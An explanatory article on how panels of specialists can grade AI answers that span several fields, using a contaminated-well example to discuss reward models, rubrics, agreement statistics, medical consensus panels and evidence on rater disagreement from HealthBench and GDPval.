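# Overseeing AI judgments that require expertise spread across many disciplines

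## When does grading an AI answer need several kinds of expert?

In human evaluation of AI, people judge whether a system's answer is correct, how good it is, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to measure the system's performance and to train it to do better. Often one competent person can judge an answer, as when a programmer checks code by reading and running it. But some questions draw on several specialties, and there may be no single person who can tell whether the answer is right.

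A town might ask an AI system what to do about a contaminated drinking-water well. The AI advises the town to reopen the well and fit a carbon filter, a tank of activated carbon that traps many pollutants as water passes through. A hydrogeologist, who studies how water moves underground, can judge whether the pollution will return. A toxicologist can judge whether the dose left in the filtered water is safe to drink, and an engineer can judge whether the filter works. The advice also assumes that the filter can handle the concentrations expected in a drought, which none of these experts can confirm alone. The hydrogeologist has to work out how concentrated the pollutant becomes when the water table falls, and the engineer has to work out how much of it the carbon can then hold back. A claim like this, whose truth depends on two or more specialties, is called a cross-field claim.

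### From a verdict to a trained model

A label is a recorded human verdict on an AI output, such as a score, a mark of "correct" or "incorrect", or a preference for one answer over another. To evaluate a model, researchers only need to count the correct answers or average the scores. Training takes more work, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score outputs roughly as the people would. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Developers use the reward model instead of human graders because people could not keep up with the number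 of answers that training generates. Lambert calls the reward model's signal "at best a proxy objective".

The middle step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The reward model gives each answer a score. If the preferred answer scores d points more than the rejected one, the model assigns that preference a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d), so a lead of zero means 50% and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences more probable. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the reward model learns an order in which no particular score means "correct", and it can learn from a comparison in which both answers are wrong. A toxicologist who prefers the more cautious of two recommendations about the well has not certified either of them. According to the same text, preference data are not ground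 truth in the way that the answers in a mathematical dataset are, because people make these judgments under time pressure, follow instructions that may be ambiguous, and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

A single preference also doesn't show which part of an answer led to it. Rubrics are the common remedy. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, each a single requirement that a grader can check separately. They distinguish holistic grading, which gives one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which split the answer into yes-or-no propositions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) brought weighted criteria into training for questions where correctness has several aspects. Under this approach, a question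 with one checkable answer can be treated as a rubric with a single criterion.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns such verdicts into a reward by adding the weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. If the rubric for the well gives a weight of 3 to each specialist's part and a weight of 1 to a pitfall, such as advising the town to reopen without further testing, an answer that avoids the pitfall but fails on toxicology earns (3 + 3 + 1) / 10, or 0.7. In this kind of training a language model usually gives the yes-or-no verdicts, and Lambert describes AI feedback replacing or extending human labels in much of the process. Human expertise is still needed when people write the criteria or check the automated verdicts, since somebody has to know whether "the remaining dose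 is safe" is true.

This is a case of the scalable oversight problem, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which credits a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, describes scalable oversight as the ability to supply reliable labels, reward signals or critiques that stay effective once models reach broadly human-level performance. It proposes studying this through experiments in which non-experts supervise a model and experts then judge how well that went. These experts have all the skills and knowledge that the task requires. No such expert exists for the well, so a panel has to fill that role, and it is uncertain whether a panel can.

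Most discussion of scalable oversight concerns answers that are too difficult for people to check. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) also consider breadth, describing solutions "too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any single human to verify comprehensively". An answer can be too broad for one person to check without being too difficult for specialists. The advice about the well may require nothing beyond present human knowledge, and each part may be routine work for somebody.

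### Three situations

Some answers split into parts that separate experts can check. If the only questions about the well were whether the pollution would return, what dose remained and whether the filter worked, the town could send each question to the right specialist and accept the advice when all three approved. Suppose all three parts are sound and each specialist judges correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three then approve 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the panel rejects more than a quarter of good answers. It is much better at stopping bad ones, since all three approve only 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) when exactly one part is unsound. If the specialists instead tend to misjudge the same answers, perhaps because the writing is muddled, they would all approve a sound answer somewhere between 73% and 90% of the time.

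The well is a harder case because correctness also depends on the cross-field claim. Suppose the three parts are sound again, but the claim about drought is false. If each specialist checks only their own part, all three still approve in 73% of cases, as often as when the claim is true, so their approval carries no information about the drought claim. Better specialists would not help, because three who never erred would approve every time, even when the filter was going to fail. A rubric with one criterion per specialist has the same flaw, since the answer can earn full reward even if the filter would fail in a dry summer.

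A claim that connects two fields needs its own check. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes BLAZE, a research system of specialised AI agents. BLAZE treats a proposed connection between two fields as a falsifiable claim, because similar terms can hide different measurements, causal assumptions or standards of evidence. Experts from both fields decide whether the connection holds, and a majority vote cannot override a substantive disagreement between them. This is a design rule, and the paper presents reliable transfer between fields as still under validation.

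Some evidence suggests that AI systems do worse on work that combines fields, which would make the missing check matter more. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a benchmark in biology, chemistry and materials science, tested 28 models. Their average accuracy was 38.6% on 602 questions within one main discipline and 32.0% on 514 questions that spanned several. When questions were grouped by number of subdiscipline labels, accuracy was about the same with one label (39.5%) and two (39.3%), and dropped only with three (32.7%) and four (30.5%). *NatureBench* (2026) tested whether coding agents could match the best published results of papers in the Nature family of journals. On the benchmark's normalised measure, the median agent result was 0.13 below the published one on 75 single-discipline tasks and 0.21 below on 15 that crossed disciplines, and nine of the ten agents had a larger shortfall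 on the cross-discipline tasks. These results fit the idea that combining fields is difficult in itself, but the cross-field items in both benchmarks may have been harder in other ways, and *NatureBench* had only 15 of them.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which specialty is relevant. Suppose the well reopens, several residents fall ill, and the AI blames the water. A toxicologist is the right person to grade that answer only if the answer is right. If the cause is an infection or lead from old household pipes, the town needs a different expert in each case, so choosing the right panel would require already knowing the diagnosis. Specialists can still give partial help. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a cardiologist cannot name the patient's disease but can say that it is not cardiovascular. They call this a complementary label, a verdict that one given option is wrong, whereas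 an ordinary label names the correct option.

These situations call for different panels, and a real question may involve more than one of them.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same verdict on the same item. If the hydrogeologist, the toxicologist and the engineer each grade only their own part of the advice, the town can't measure agreement, because no two of them have judged the same thing. To learn how reliable the toxicological verdict is, the town needs a second toxicologist to grade the same part.

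Suppose it finds one, and the two of them score five AI answers from 0 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Toxicologist B | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Rater A passes two of the five answers and rater B passes four. They give the same verdict on answers 1, 4 and 5, so their raw agreement is 60%. Some of that agreement could be chance. If A passed 40% of answers at random and B passed 80%, both would pass the same answer 32% of the time and both would fail it 12% of the time, so they would agree 44% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. Here that gives (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.29. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means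 perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure for larger groups of raters.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is calculated from the scores themselves. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here the variance of interest is the real spread between answers, which is 5. The toxicologists' constant two-point gap adds a variance of 2, and nothing else varies, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 5 / 7, or 0.71. The ICC for consistency leaves out constant gaps between raters, and it equals 1 because A and B order and space the answers identically.

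The same ten scores give 60%, 0.29, 0.71 or 1, depending on the statistic, so a report that quotes only one can make the toxicologists look unreliable or interchangeable. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ICC when they differ, because a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias between raters. They consider an ICC below 0.5 clearly poor, because the unwanted variation then exceeds the variation of interest. Values above 0.8 or 0.9 are often considered good or excellent, but the ICC needed depends on the use.

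Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be low even when raters usually agree, if most answers deserve the same verdict. McHugh's tutorial on rater reliability for medical researchers cites a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal laboratory samples in which raw agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, which leaves little room to show agreement beyond chance. The correction assumes that raters guess, which trained specialists may seldom do. McHugh therefore advises calculating both figures, but considers a kappa below 0.60 inadequate. None of these statistics measures correctness, since two toxicologists who learned the same outdated safety limit will agree even when both are wrong.

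### Where disagreement comes from

Some disagreement is noise, as when a rater loses concentration, misreads the question or clicks the wrong box. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for any unwanted variation that obscures the true label, including variation caused by unclear guidelines. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates error, where the rater did not follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions did not determine an answer. The two need different remedies. If the form never stated whether "safe" meant safe for adults or for infants, retraining the toxicologist will not fix the problem, and neither will adding raters, though extra raters do help against random slips.

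The two toxicologists in the table differ only in how they use the scale. They see the same differences between answers, but B gives higher scores. Many people respond to this by discarding the scores and keeping only the rankings. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), a theoretical study of how to combine reviewers' ratings, shows that the scores contain usable information even when each reviewer distorts the scale in an arbitrary and unknown way. Some methods that use the scores do better than any method that uses the rankings alone.

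Raters may also apply different standards. Two toxicologists can accept the same estimate of the remaining dose and the same evidence of harm but still disagree, because one is satisfied with the legal limit and the other wants a margin for infants. More data about the well would not resolve their disagreement. *Maximizing Signal* treats disagreement that stems from personal beliefs and experience as signal that researchers should record and analyse. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random from systematic variation among raters and points out that a model can learn the systematic part, for individuals and for groups. In a mixed panel, the obvious way to group raters is by profession. If engineers generally tolerate more risk than toxicologists, the panel's average score depends on how many of each the town happened to invite.

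The last source of disagreement is different knowledge, which is the reason to use a mixed panel. Suppose all three specialists give a verdict on the whole recommendation. The engineer approves, having seen the filter perform well at ordinary concentrations. The toxicologist approves based on the engineer's figures. The hydrogeologist objects, knowing what a dry year does to the groundwater. A majority vote would discard the only verdict that took the drought into account. The recorded labels show only a two-to-one split, so someone has to ask the hydrogeologist for the reason to distinguish this objection from a mistake or a stricter standard.

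## How can specialists be organised into a panel?

A composite panel is a group of raters who together cover all the specialties an answer needs. For the contaminated well, the panel would be a hydrogeologist, a toxicologist and an engineer. A town can use the same three people in at least five ways. Suppose it has 1,000 AI answers to grade, and a rating is one person's verdict on one answer.

| Arrangement | Ratings for 1,000 answers | Other costs |
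|---|---|---|
| Everyone grades the whole answer | 3,000 | Each person has to judge every part |
| Each grades only their own field | 3,000 | Someone has to write the criteria first |
| Grade alone, discuss, grade again | 6,000 | Meetings |
| Report to a chair | 4,000 | The chair reads three reports per answer |
| Grade in sequence, with power to stop | 1,000 to 3,000 | Answers wait for the next specialist |

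### Five arrangements

When everyone grades the whole answer, each specialist reads the full recommendation and gives one verdict without consulting the others. The town can then measure how much they agree. The hydrogeologist can object that a drought would overload the filter, and anyone can spot a contradiction between two paragraphs. But each specialist lacks the expertise to judge most of the recommendation. The toxicologist, who has never designed a filter, has to guess about it or believe what the AI wrote, and may be persuaded by a confident tone alone.

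The town could instead give each specialist only the criteria in their own field. Each rating then takes less time, and a failed criterion shows which part of the answer is wrong. The panel catches errors within each field but leaves the drought claim unchecked. This arrangement depends heavily on whoever wrote the criteria, because a specialist who notices a problem that no criterion covers has nowhere to record it. Adding a comments box is an easy way to partly fix this.

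In the third arrangement, specialists grade alone, see each other's verdicts, discuss them and grade again. The hydrogeologist can say how concentrated the pollutant gets in a dry year, and the engineer can then work out whether the filter would hold it. Discussion can also correct verdicts that came from misreading the question. However, 1,000 five-minute discussions would take each specialist 83 hours. A forceful engineer could also talk the hydrogeologist out of a correct objection, and the final labels would then show three experts in agreement.

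Alternatively, each specialist can write a short report for a chair, who combines the reports into one verdict. A good chair will notice that the hydrogeologist predicts high concentrations in dry years while the engineer has assumed ordinary years, and will ask the engineer about it. If neither report mentions drought, though, the chair may have no reason to ask. The same chair also decides every verdict, so a chair who trained as an engineer might give engineering too much weight in all 1,000. To check for this, the town can give a sample of the same reports to a second chair.

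Finally, the specialists can grade in sequence. An answer passes only if all three approve it, and once one of them rejects it, the rest don't grade it. Suppose each specialist judges their own part correctly 90% of the time, and that out of 1,000 answers, half are sound and half fail on hydrogeology. The panel needs about 1,950 ratings if the hydrogeologist goes first and about 2,710 if the hydrogeologist goes last, so it saves work to start with whoever is most likely to find a fault. But some labels will be missing, because the toxicologist never sees the answers that the hydrogeologist rejected, and nobody corrects a mistaken rejection. A sequence can deal with the drought claim if the hydrogeologist writes down the expected concentration and the engineer then grades the filter against it, but someone has to think to ask for that figure.

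### Choices that affect every arrangement

If the panel has only one toxicologist, that person's careless mistakes are recorded as the panel's judgment on toxicology. The town could hire two specialists per field and call in a third whenever those two disagree. If each grades only their own field, with 90% accuracy and independent errors as before, the panel approves 92% of sound answers instead of 73%, and fewer than 3% of answers with one unsound part instead of 8%. This takes about 6.5 ratings per answer rather than 3. Having a second specialist in each field grade only a random fifth of the answers would take 3.6 ratings per answer. The town could then estimate how reliable its labels are, though few of them would be corrected.

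Panel members' fields can also overlap. A hydrogeologist who has worked at a treatment plant can grade the filter as well as the groundwater, which gives the town a second opinion on the filter without a second engineer. Someone who knows both fields might also think of the drought problem unprompted. The second opinion is worth less if the hydrogeologist learned about filters from the panel's engineer.

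Raters need a way to say that a question is outside their field. Suppose the filter is unsuitable and all three specialists must pass or fail it. The engineer is right 90% of the time, while the other two are guessing. A majority vote then passes the filter 30% of the time, compared with 10% if the engineer decided alone. An "outside my field" option removes the guesses. It also exposes gaps in the panel. If all three choose it for the drought claim, the town knows that nobody has checked it.

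"Outside my field" has to be a separate option from "uncertain", which a toxicologist might choose after reading all the evidence on a chemical and finding that it conflicts. The town should store "outside my field" as a missing verdict, because entering a 5 on a ten-point scale would record a lukewarm opinion that nobody held. The main danger is that raters will overuse the option to finish a tedious form quickly. Comparing how often raters in the same field choose it should reveal this.

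Another choice is whether raters see each other's verdicts. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, measured how far people change their ratings after seeing those of others. They had 346 English clinicians in 20 groups rate treatments for three conditions, including chronic fatigue and back pain, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants then saw their group's ratings and rated again, in most groups after a discussion. For every point that someone's first rating was above or below the group's median (its middle rating), their second moved about 0.3 points back towards it. Some of that movement may have come from correcting careless first ratings, and some from conformity. If the town collects verdicts before raters see each other's, and keeps them after the discussion, it can at least see who moved and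 ask why.

Someone also has to decide which specialties the panel needs. Medical panels tend to follow local custom. An American panel on when to operate on blocked heart arteries had three heart surgeons, four cardiologists and two general internists. A Spanish panel on the same question had no internists, because internists in Spain do not take part in such decisions. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates consisted entirely of urologists for a similar reason. Custom offers less guidance for AI, because users ask about anything. The person who sorts the questions may also not recognise that a question about a well is partly a question about drought. Specialists can correct the choice of panel if their form includes the question "Who else should see this?"

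### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

Medicine has a well-documented version of grading alone, discussing and grading again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), developed it to decide when a medical procedure is worth doing. The RAND/UCLA method adds a meeting to the Delphi method, which RAND dates to the late 1940s and early 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again.

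Researchers first review the evidence and write a list of clinical scenarios, often several hundred. Each describes a type of patient narrowly enough that the same decision should suit everyone who fits the description. The researchers also define the terms, so that "high surgical risk" means the same thing to every panellist. The earliest panels had nine members, and later ones have had between seven and fifteen. Most include both doctors who perform the procedure and doctors from related specialties, and some also include primary care doctors.

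In the first round, panellists work alone and rate each scenario from 1 (highly inappropriate) to 9 (highly appropriate). A procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. The standard method has no "outside my field" option, and the organisers follow up on any rating a panellist leaves blank.

The second round takes place at a one- or two-day meeting. Each panellist receives a sheet showing how many panellists gave each rating, with their own marked. A moderator concentrates on scenarios where the ratings are far apart and tries to find out whether the panellists disagree about medicine or are picturing different patients. If they are picturing different patients, the panel can split the scenario in two. Everyone then rates every scenario again. The moderator does not press for consensus, because the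 purpose is to find out where the experts agree.

The researchers then classify each scenario by its median rating and whether the panel disagreed. On a nine-member panel, disagreement means that at least three members gave a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three gave a rating from 7 to 9. Without disagreement, the procedure is classed as appropriate if the median is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. All other scenarios are classed as uncertain. Disagreement requires at least four members at each end of the scale on a panel of 11 to 13, and at least five on a panel of 14 to 16.

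Imagine that nine specialists rate the advice to reopen the well.

| | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Hydrogeologists | 2, 2, 3 |
| Toxicologists | 7, 7, 8 |
| Engineers | 8, 8, 9 |

The median is 7, which would normally make the advice appropriate. Because three ratings are at the low end and six at the high end, the panel disagrees and the advice is uncertain. This is sensible because one whole specialty objects. But if the town had replaced one hydrogeologist with a fourth engineer who also gave an 8, only two ratings would be low and the advice would be rated appropriate. Under this rule, a specialty needs three of the nine seats before its objection alone can count as disagreement.

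A later definition treats the same ratings differently, using the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles, roughly the middle 40% of the panel. The panel disagrees if that range is wider than 2.35 plus 1.5 times the distance between its midpoint and 5, the centre of the scale. This definition works for a panel of any size, and several researchers who compared the two on real data found it more logical. For the well, the range runs from 4.6 to 8. Its width of 3.4 is below the threshold of 4.3, so there is no disagreement and the advice is appropriate. Discounting a minority at one end of the scale is reasonable when the panellists have similar expertise, but in a composite panel that minority may be the only people who understand the groundwater.

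Discussion could also hide the objection. A hydrogeologist who began at 2 while the median was 7 would move up by about 1.5 points, going by the average movement Carpenter and colleagues measured. If one of the three ended at 4, the panel would no longer count as disagreeing, even under the original rule. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, found that agreement increased between rounds when Dutch cardiologists and heart surgeons rated 1,126 scenarios. Greater agreement is welcome if the panellists persuaded each other with evidence, but the ratings alone cannot show whether they did.

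There is better evidence that the final classifications can be right. In 1984 a panel rated an operation to clear blocked arteries in the neck, when only one randomised trial of it existed. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) compared the ratings with later trials, which confirmed them for 44 scenarios and refuted none. Those scenarios covered almost 30% of the operations performed in 1981, so the ratings for most operations remained untested. Agreement between panels also depends on the subject. When researchers randomly assigned experts to three parallel panels, the panels agreed well about surgery for blocked heart arteries but not well enough about hysterectomy, where the evidence was weaker.

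### Do doctors favour their own procedures?

Hutchings and Raine (2006) recommend mixed panels because these can take account of a wider range of opinion. Their paper, *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, examined 22 studies that compared individual participants and 30 that compared whole groups. Specialty was the only participant characteristic for which the review found much general evidence of an effect. Doctors who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who do not.

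In *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, a panel of three vascular surgeons and six other doctors used a nine-point scale to rate surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 scenarios, the surgeons' average rating for appropriateness was 5.1 and the other doctors' was 4.5. When the panel rated whether surgery was necessary in 221 scenarios, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. Differences of this size can move a borderline scenario from one category to another. According to the study, a panel's summary rating can conceal marked disagreement between specialties.

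These figures do not show which doctors were right. The surgeons may have been biased towards an operation they earn their living from, or they may have known more about how well patients recover from it.

In the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points higher than general practitioners did, which fits the usual pattern of specialists favouring their own treatments. General practitioners were slightly more favourable towards antidepressants, which they often prescribe, but also towards brief psychodynamic therapy, a talking treatment usually provided by specialists. Profession made the largest difference to the ratings, but a preference for one's own treatments does not explain all of that difference.

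A mixed panel may also change how people respond to discussion. In *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives*, Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022) ran three online panels that rated the seriousness of health problems affecting mothers and children. One had 60 professionals, one had 60 pregnant or recently pregnant women, and one had 30 people from each group. Participants changed 55% of their ratings after an anonymous discussion. Based on these results and earlier research, the researchers offer a hypothesis for later studies to test, that patients are more likely to change their ratings in mixed panels, while professionals are more likely to do so in panels made up only of professionals. Patients may defer to professionals, or they may learn more from them than from each other.

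### Tumour boards

In many hospitals, specialists meet regularly to discuss cancer patients, in what is called a tumour board or multidisciplinary team meeting. Members contribute knowledge from their own fields, and the group makes a single treatment recommendation. This resembles reporting to a chair, except that the specialists all meet together.

Tumor boards can change treatment plans often. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* includes a study of 149 patients in which the board recommended changing the planned surgery for 77 (52%). The board also changed the interpretation of scans for 45% of patients and of tissue samples for 29%. Some of those changes may have come simply from having a second radiologist or pathologist look, which does not require a mixed panel. The study also reports how often plans changed rather than how often they improved.

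The evidence that tumor boards improve survival is mixed. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care* describes a 2008 review of 16 lung cancer studies, which found stronger evidence that boards change treatment than that they help patients live longer. *Higher number of multidisciplinary tumor board meetings per case* cites studies linking boards to better survival in lung, breast, liver, and head and neck cancers, but also studies that found no significant improvement in pancreatic cancer, colorectal cancer and two others. Most hospitals with boards probably differ from those without them in other ways, such as staffing. A randomised trial could separate the effect of boards from these differences, but *Clinical audit of multidisciplinary care at a medium-sized hospital in Spain* says such trials are no longer possible because boards have become so widespread.

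Specialists who attend a board also don't always contribute to it. British guidelines require surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses to contribute to every case. Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues (2021), in *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, filmed 822 case discussions at three hospitals and analysed 24 of them in detail. All five professions spoke in only 8% of those 24, and in more than half only two or three did. Surgeons took part in every stage of the discussion, from presenting the case to announcing the decision, in 83% of cases, compared with 8% for oncologists. The sample was small and left out cases with a specific question for, say, the radiologist, so those specialists may speak more often than they did here. Some silent members may also have had nothing to add.

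Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 studies and found that time pressure and missing information commonly limited discussion. In one of them, by Khassan and colleagues, surgeons contributed less at centres with heavy caseloads, and fewer patients with ovarian cancer had surgery there. This is only an association, but it suggests that who speaks can affect patients' treatment. Schweiger and colleagues conclude that researchers still have not adequately evaluated how tumour boards benefit patients.

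A quiet member can still affect a panel's decision. *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* found that nurses mostly responded to what others had said. In one case, the radiologist and pathologist had reported a harmless abscess, and the surgeon asked whether everyone was happy. A nurse asked a question, and the team talked for three more minutes and then decided to review the case. If the nurse had been filling in a form limited to nursing criteria, the question might never have come up.

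### Using these methods for AI answers

The most obvious obstacle is the number of AI answers to review. Soukup and colleagues filmed a breast cancer board in which about 11 people spent an average of 2 minutes 25 seconds on each patient, or about 27 minutes of staff time. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 AI answers would take more than 440 hours of staff time, not including preparation.

RAND/UCLA panellists work much faster, rating 150 to 200 scenarios an hour once they are used to the form, because neighbouring scenarios differ only in a detail, such as one test result. AI answers are free text, and a specialist has to read each one. The method is more useful as a model for dividing the work. Its panels judge each type of patient once, and other people then apply those judgments to individual medical records. A panel on wells could likewise agree on a criterion such as "the answer shows that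 the filter can handle drought concentrations", along with the figures needed to check it. Cheaper graders could then apply it to thousands of answers about that well. This works best when similar questions recur, and the panel has to meet again when the evidence changes.

The findings about who dominates a discussion are harder to transfer. Tumour board members know each other's rank and have to keep working together, whereas people grading AI answers may be strangers working online. Anonymous written discussion, which Khodyakov and colleagues used, should reduce the influence of rank, but it may also make a spontaneous question like the nurse's less likely. When a board lacks information about a patient, it can ask the doctor who examined them. Graders usually have only the text of the AI's answer, so they need a way to record that it leaves out information they require.

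It is also unclear whether specialists would favour AI answers as surgeons favour surgery. The engineer has no loyalty to the AI system, but may still be too generous to an answer that recommends a filter. However, Hutchings and Raine found that professionals were more critical of performance criteria when the criteria applied to them, and an engineer might similarly be too hard on a system that could take over engineering work. None of these medical studies involved AI-written answers, so they cannot settle the question. A town that stores each rater's profession with every label can look for this bias by having all three professions grade some of the same answers and comparing their averages, as the aneurysm study did with its surgeons.

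## How much do specialists disagree when they grade AI answers?

When two doctors independently check the same AI answer against the same criterion, they disagree about one time in five. Studies of other graders and other kinds of answers report disagreement of roughly 10% to 30%. Nearly all of these figures measure disagreement within one profession, because evaluators usually send each answer to a single kind of expert. There is very little evidence on how much experts from different professions disagree, which a town would also need to know if it wanted a hydrogeologist, a toxicologist and an engineer to grade advice about its well.

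### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well AI models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a newer Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. An AI model, GPT-4.1, does the routine grading. To check it, OpenAI had physicians grade a large sample of answers, and their verdicts also show how often physicians disagree with each other.

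*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an AI answer met a given criterion. 94% of the items had exactly two graders, and graders disagreed on 22.5% of all items. Physicians passed 77% of items, so two who passed items at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of a little under 0.4, well below the 0.60 that McHugh considers the minimum acceptable level.

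Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some requirements are harder to meet than others. Neither explained the other 81.8%. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so retraining the harshest and most generous graders would have barely reduced it.

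That large remainder could arise because some physicians consistently judge certain kinds of answer differently from their colleagues, or because the same physician judges the same answer differently on different days. Only repeated grading could separate the two, and no HealthBench physician graded the same item twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

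Missing information was one of the few factors clearly associated with more disagreement. For part of HealthBench, a separate group of physicians had marked whether each conversation left something uncertain, and why. When the user had omitted relevant facts or phrased the question ambiguously, graders split on 28.0% of items. When the only uncertainty was medical, because doctors do not know the answer, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but they disagree more when each has to guess what the patient meant. Evaluators could reduce some of this disagreement by supplying the missing facts before grading, but most would remain, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

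OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations between clinicians and AI. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, ran current models on the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional and had another AI model grade the answers against physician-developed rubrics. Across ten leading models, the median score on cases involving several body systems was 42.2 out of 100, the lowest of 14 categories, compared with 58.7 for cases about the nervous system. Cases involving several body systems are also the most likely to need several specialists. The models may answer these cases badly, or the rubrics may be more demanding, and the scores do not measure how much physicians would agree about them.

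### GDPval

OpenAI also tests models on professional work outside medicine. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might be to write a legal memo, forecast sales or design a factory layout. For 220 tasks, graders from the same occupation compared an AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

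The researchers scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0.5 when one prefers the AI's work and the other calls it a tie. Agreement averaged 71%. This is a modest improvement on chance, since graders would average 50% if they tossed a coin to choose between the AI and the human, and 56% if they chose at random among all three verdicts.

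Some of that disagreement may be about taste, because graders often judged style, layout and appearance as well as accuracy. Graders agreed most about the weaker models' work, which was easier to tell apart from a professional's. If that pattern continues, graders will agree less as AI work gets better, even if they are just as careful.

The 71% describes disagreement only within occupations, because an accountant's task never went to a lawyer. The selection process probably also removed many tasks that needed expertise from more than one occupation. Before a task entered the set, a reviewer from the occupation had to confirm that another member of that occupation could complete it with the material provided, which would rule out a task such as giving advice on a contaminated well.

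### One rater or the average of several

Higher agreement is possible when questions have short, checkable answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five AI models answer questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Ten physicians marked the answers to the same 200 questions correct or incorrect, without discussing them. On average, two physicians gave the same verdict 84% of the time, and the average kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on which model had written the answers. The physicians could also see the flashcard's official answer, which must have helped them agree. When they rated how difficult the questions were, with no official answer to guide them, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21.

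The physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, as the town's panel could by choosing "outside my field". The typical physician abstained on about 3% of ratings for the easiest questions and 14% for the hardest. The agreement figures exclude abstentions, so they cover only the answers that both physicians felt able to judge.

Specialists seem to disagree somewhat more about longer answers. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored responses to cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool for clinicians, agreed 77% of the time.

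Agreement was far lower in a Japanese study of explanatory writing. Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing*, asked seven AI models to explain 23 pathology reports to a new trainee doctor. Five pathologists and three clinicians rated the explanations from 1 (not functioning as an explanation) to 5 (usable without changes). The researchers calculated a separate intraclass correlation (ICC) for each model and each group of raters. The highest single-rater ICC for any model was 0.14 among the pathologists and 0.23 among the clinicians.

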